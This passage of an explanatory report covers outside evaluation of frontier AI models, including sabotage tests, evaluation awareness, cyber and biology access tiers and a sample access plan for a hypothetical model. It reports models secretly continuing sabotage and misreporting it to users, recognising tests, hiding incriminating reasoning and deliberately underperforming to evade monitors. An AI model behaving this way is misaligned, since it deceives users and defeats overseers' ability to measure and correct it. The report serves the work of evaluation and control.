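Mythos Preview was also more deceptive. When it continued the sabotage from a record that included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match its report to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. If those rates hold for all cases where the models continued the sabotage, Mythos Preview secretly continued it in about 4.6% of the records it received, and Opus 4.6 in about 0.2%.

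Companies rarely hand an agent a half-finished act of sabotage, though it could happen where several agents share a project. AISI therefore treats these results as less direct evidence than those from the unprompted test. AISI also thinks a model that continues sabotage might be more likely to start it in situations nobody has tested, but it doesn't know how strong this link is.

Finding no sabotage in the unprompted test is only partly reassuring. If AISI had run each scenario once and the scenarios were a random sample of real work, which they aren't, the result would rule out only sabotage rates above about 1%. A company whose agents did 10,000 such tasks a month could still have 100 acts of sabotage in that time.

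AISI's graders may also have missed some sabotage. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which describes an earlier round, notes that a grader is hard to tune without confirmed cases. The artificial sabotage records could help, because AISI knows what is wrong in them. Kirk, Souly and colleagues, who wrote the full paper, also report that all four models sometimes left tasks partly undone. Unfinished tasks are usually innocent, but careful sabotage would look the same.

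The greatest difficulty is evaluation awareness. When AISI asked, all four models could reliably tell its scenarios from records of real use. Opus 4.7, which had the best results, was also notably more likely to say without being asked that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that good test results are a weaker basis for policy than many current frameworks assume.

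AISI ran into the same problem in its follow-up to the July incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), it tested several models in simulations and asked them whether the software maintainer they were dealing with was real. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than any other model, and all of them were for believing that the maintainer was simulated. AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because Astra recognised the simulation too often for the results to be trustworthy.

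Simulated tools are the right place to start, because a bad result is informative and harms no one. If the evaluator suspects that the model did well because it detected the test, she needs a more realistic environment and a closer look at the model, neither of which requires internet access. An embedded evaluator can use the company's own systems, with stand-ins for anything valuable.

As in other propensity tests, the main runs should use the release version. Monitors can watch without intervening, as OpenAI arranged in its simulated tests of whether Astra would cheat, but this is safe only because nothing in the simulation is real. This setup shows the evaluator what the model would do and whether the monitor would have noticed.

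The evaluator also needs the model's reasoning text, though it is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. This doesn't show that Astra does so habitually, but the ability matters in every domain, because a low score in biology or hacking is good evidence of low capability only if the model was trying.

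Few people can do this work well, and those who do need unusually deep access. For example, thezvi reports that for the first stage of Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI, the company has agreed to provide training checkpoints, records of how it intervened in training, and behaviour that its monitors flagged. It therefore makes sense to admit a few specialists and give them extensive access.

### How developers set levels and restrict customers

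OpenAI and Anthropic already treat domains separately. Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber* lists GPT-6 Cyber as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement, with no rating for persuasion. A single access level for the whole model would be too loose for cybersecurity or too strict for the other domains.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 concedes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judges that it hasn't crossed CB-2. To test for CB-2, evaluators need experts working with the model, because only experts would have much chance of designing new weapons. A trial with novices provides some evidence about known weapons but very little about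 new ones.

OpenAI restricts customers most tightly in cybersecurity, through a programme called Daybreak. Approved customers with Daybreak Blue can use OpenAI's general models for defensive work without the usual filters. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained in hacking, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised work like testing a client's defences. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to select Red customers only and opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Red customers. OpenAI seems to restrict mostly its newest cyber model, and to loosen access as that model ages.

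The entry conditions for Daybreak Red resemble those that Hurel and colleagues propose for evaluators. According to Atom Heart Magazine, companies must prove their identity, accept limits on what they do, and pass a review of their purpose and security. Individual researchers can join only by invitation, and need identity checks, a legal declaration and a hardware security key.

These levels may change. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), so an evaluator who reports that a model is "below Critical" should say which version of the framework she means.

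### Testers are not customers

OpenAI calls the first outsiders with full access to Astra's hacking abilities "alpha testers", a confusing name because they are mostly there to use the model. Fortune (2026) describes them as a small group of partners and reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive security as a critical source of revenue. Their experience is useful, but any praise they give the model as customers shouldn't be treated as an assessment of its dangers.

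A customer needs a model that does authorised work and refuses the rest, but an evaluator has to find out what happens when those limits fail. On RemoteExploitBench, Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every task, while GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% and failed one, which implies that the test has about 20 tasks. An evaluator with Blue access would have scored Astra at zero without learning anything about its skill.

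More permissive versions aren't always stronger. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Cyber solved all 11 scenarios of one benchmark at least once, while Astra solved 8. But on a larger set of 288 challenges, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 and Astra solved 96, a difference that could be due to chance. An evaluator should therefore test both versions before deciding which one represents the most capability an attacker could get.

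The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes tests of a model's underlying ability from tests of its safeguards. Evaluators measuring ability may need a version with limited safety training, and should give stronger security guarantees in return. Those trying to break the safeguards need representative ones in place, along with a list of known weaknesses so that they don't waste time rediscovering them.

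A test without safeguards also doesn't predict what customers will experience. OpenAI made this point about the tests at AISI and Irregular in which its models reached the internet, noting that the settings didn't reflect ordinary deployment. Such tests still matter, because someone who steals a model or finds a jailbreak won't be using the ordinary settings either.

In biology, Liu and colleagues suggest that no customer should have access to a model's ability to evade DNA order checks, and that researchers who verify their identity should get tiered access to DNA design and robot programming. But evaluators should be able to test all three. Outside testing is more important when a developer withholds an ability from customers, because few other outsiders will see it in use.

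Evaluators' access should also have its own contract, because a company can close a customer account that breaks its terms of service. An evaluator who is a paying customer may hesitate to publish something that puts her subscription at risk.

### An access plan for an invented model

Larch 2 is a hypothetical model that answers questions, writes code and runs tools. Its developer's own tests put it slightly below a danger threshold in both biology and cyber, and the company wants to release it in six weeks. An outside organisation has a separate team for each domain.

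| | Biology | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to test | Larch 2 adds little to the help that people can already get for dangerous laboratory work | Larch 2 can't take over a defended company network by itself, and stays within its permitted scope |
| Reach | Text only at first, then a sealed sandbox with design software and a robot simulator; no real robot, orders or internet | A sealed cyber range, and a simulated internet for the scope test; no live access |
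| Version | Helpful-only for ability; release version with all safeguards for refusals; reasoning text for both | Helpful-only with misuse classifiers off for ability; release version for scope; reasoning text for both |
| Runs | 500 questions, five times each; six specialists for eight days each; three harmless agent tasks, 30 runs each | 30 runs on the range, up to 48 hours each; 299 short runs of the scope test |
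| Days | 20 business days: 3 for questions, 8 for specialists, 5 for agent tasks, 4 for repeats on the final version | 20 business days: 3 for set-up checks, 6 for the range, 6 for the scope test, 5 for repeats on the final version |
| Supervision | Named accounts, logged requests, and a biosecurity lead who reviews transcripts daily | Live monitoring of commands, with a person on call day and night who can end any run |
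| Stop rule | Pause if a specialist obtains a complete and credible route to a weapon, or if transcripts leave restricted storage | Stop every run if an agent contacts an unlisted address, leaves the sandbox or finds a real credential |
| Reporting | Developer and government institute within 24 hours of a serious finding; public summary without hazardous details | The same, plus private notice to the makers of any software in which the agent finds an unknown flaw |

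The numbers in the cyber column follow from earlier calculations. Thirty runs, done ten at a time with a limit of 48 hours each, take up to six days. They would cost about $13,000 at $429 per run, the median cost of GPT-6 Astra's runs on Zero Energy. If all 30 fail, the true success rate is probably below 9.5%. If half succeed, it is probably between 31% and 69%. The column includes 299 short runs because that many without a breach would put the breach rate below 1%, at least in situations like the simulated ones.

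The biology team starts with text-only tests and moves to agentic tests late in the schedule, because the design tasks matter less if the model can't answer basic questions. It runs each agentic task as many times as the cyber team does, so its results are about as precise. The specialists' eight days take up the largest share of the schedule.

Before either team begins, each works through the checklist for agent tests and writes down what result would justify more access. If Larch 2 does better than trained biologists on the design tasks, or gives the specialists useful help they couldn't find elsewhere, the evaluator should ask for an uplift trial with harmless materials. The trial wouldn't fit into 20 days, since participants in Hong and colleagues' study attended up to 39 sessions. Without it, she can report what the model knows and can design, but not whether a beginner would succeed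 in a laboratory.

In cyber, if a model solves the range every time, the range is too easy for it, and the next step is a harder range rather than internet access. If Larch 2 attacks a simulated outsider even once, the developer should find out why before letting any version of the model work online without close supervision.
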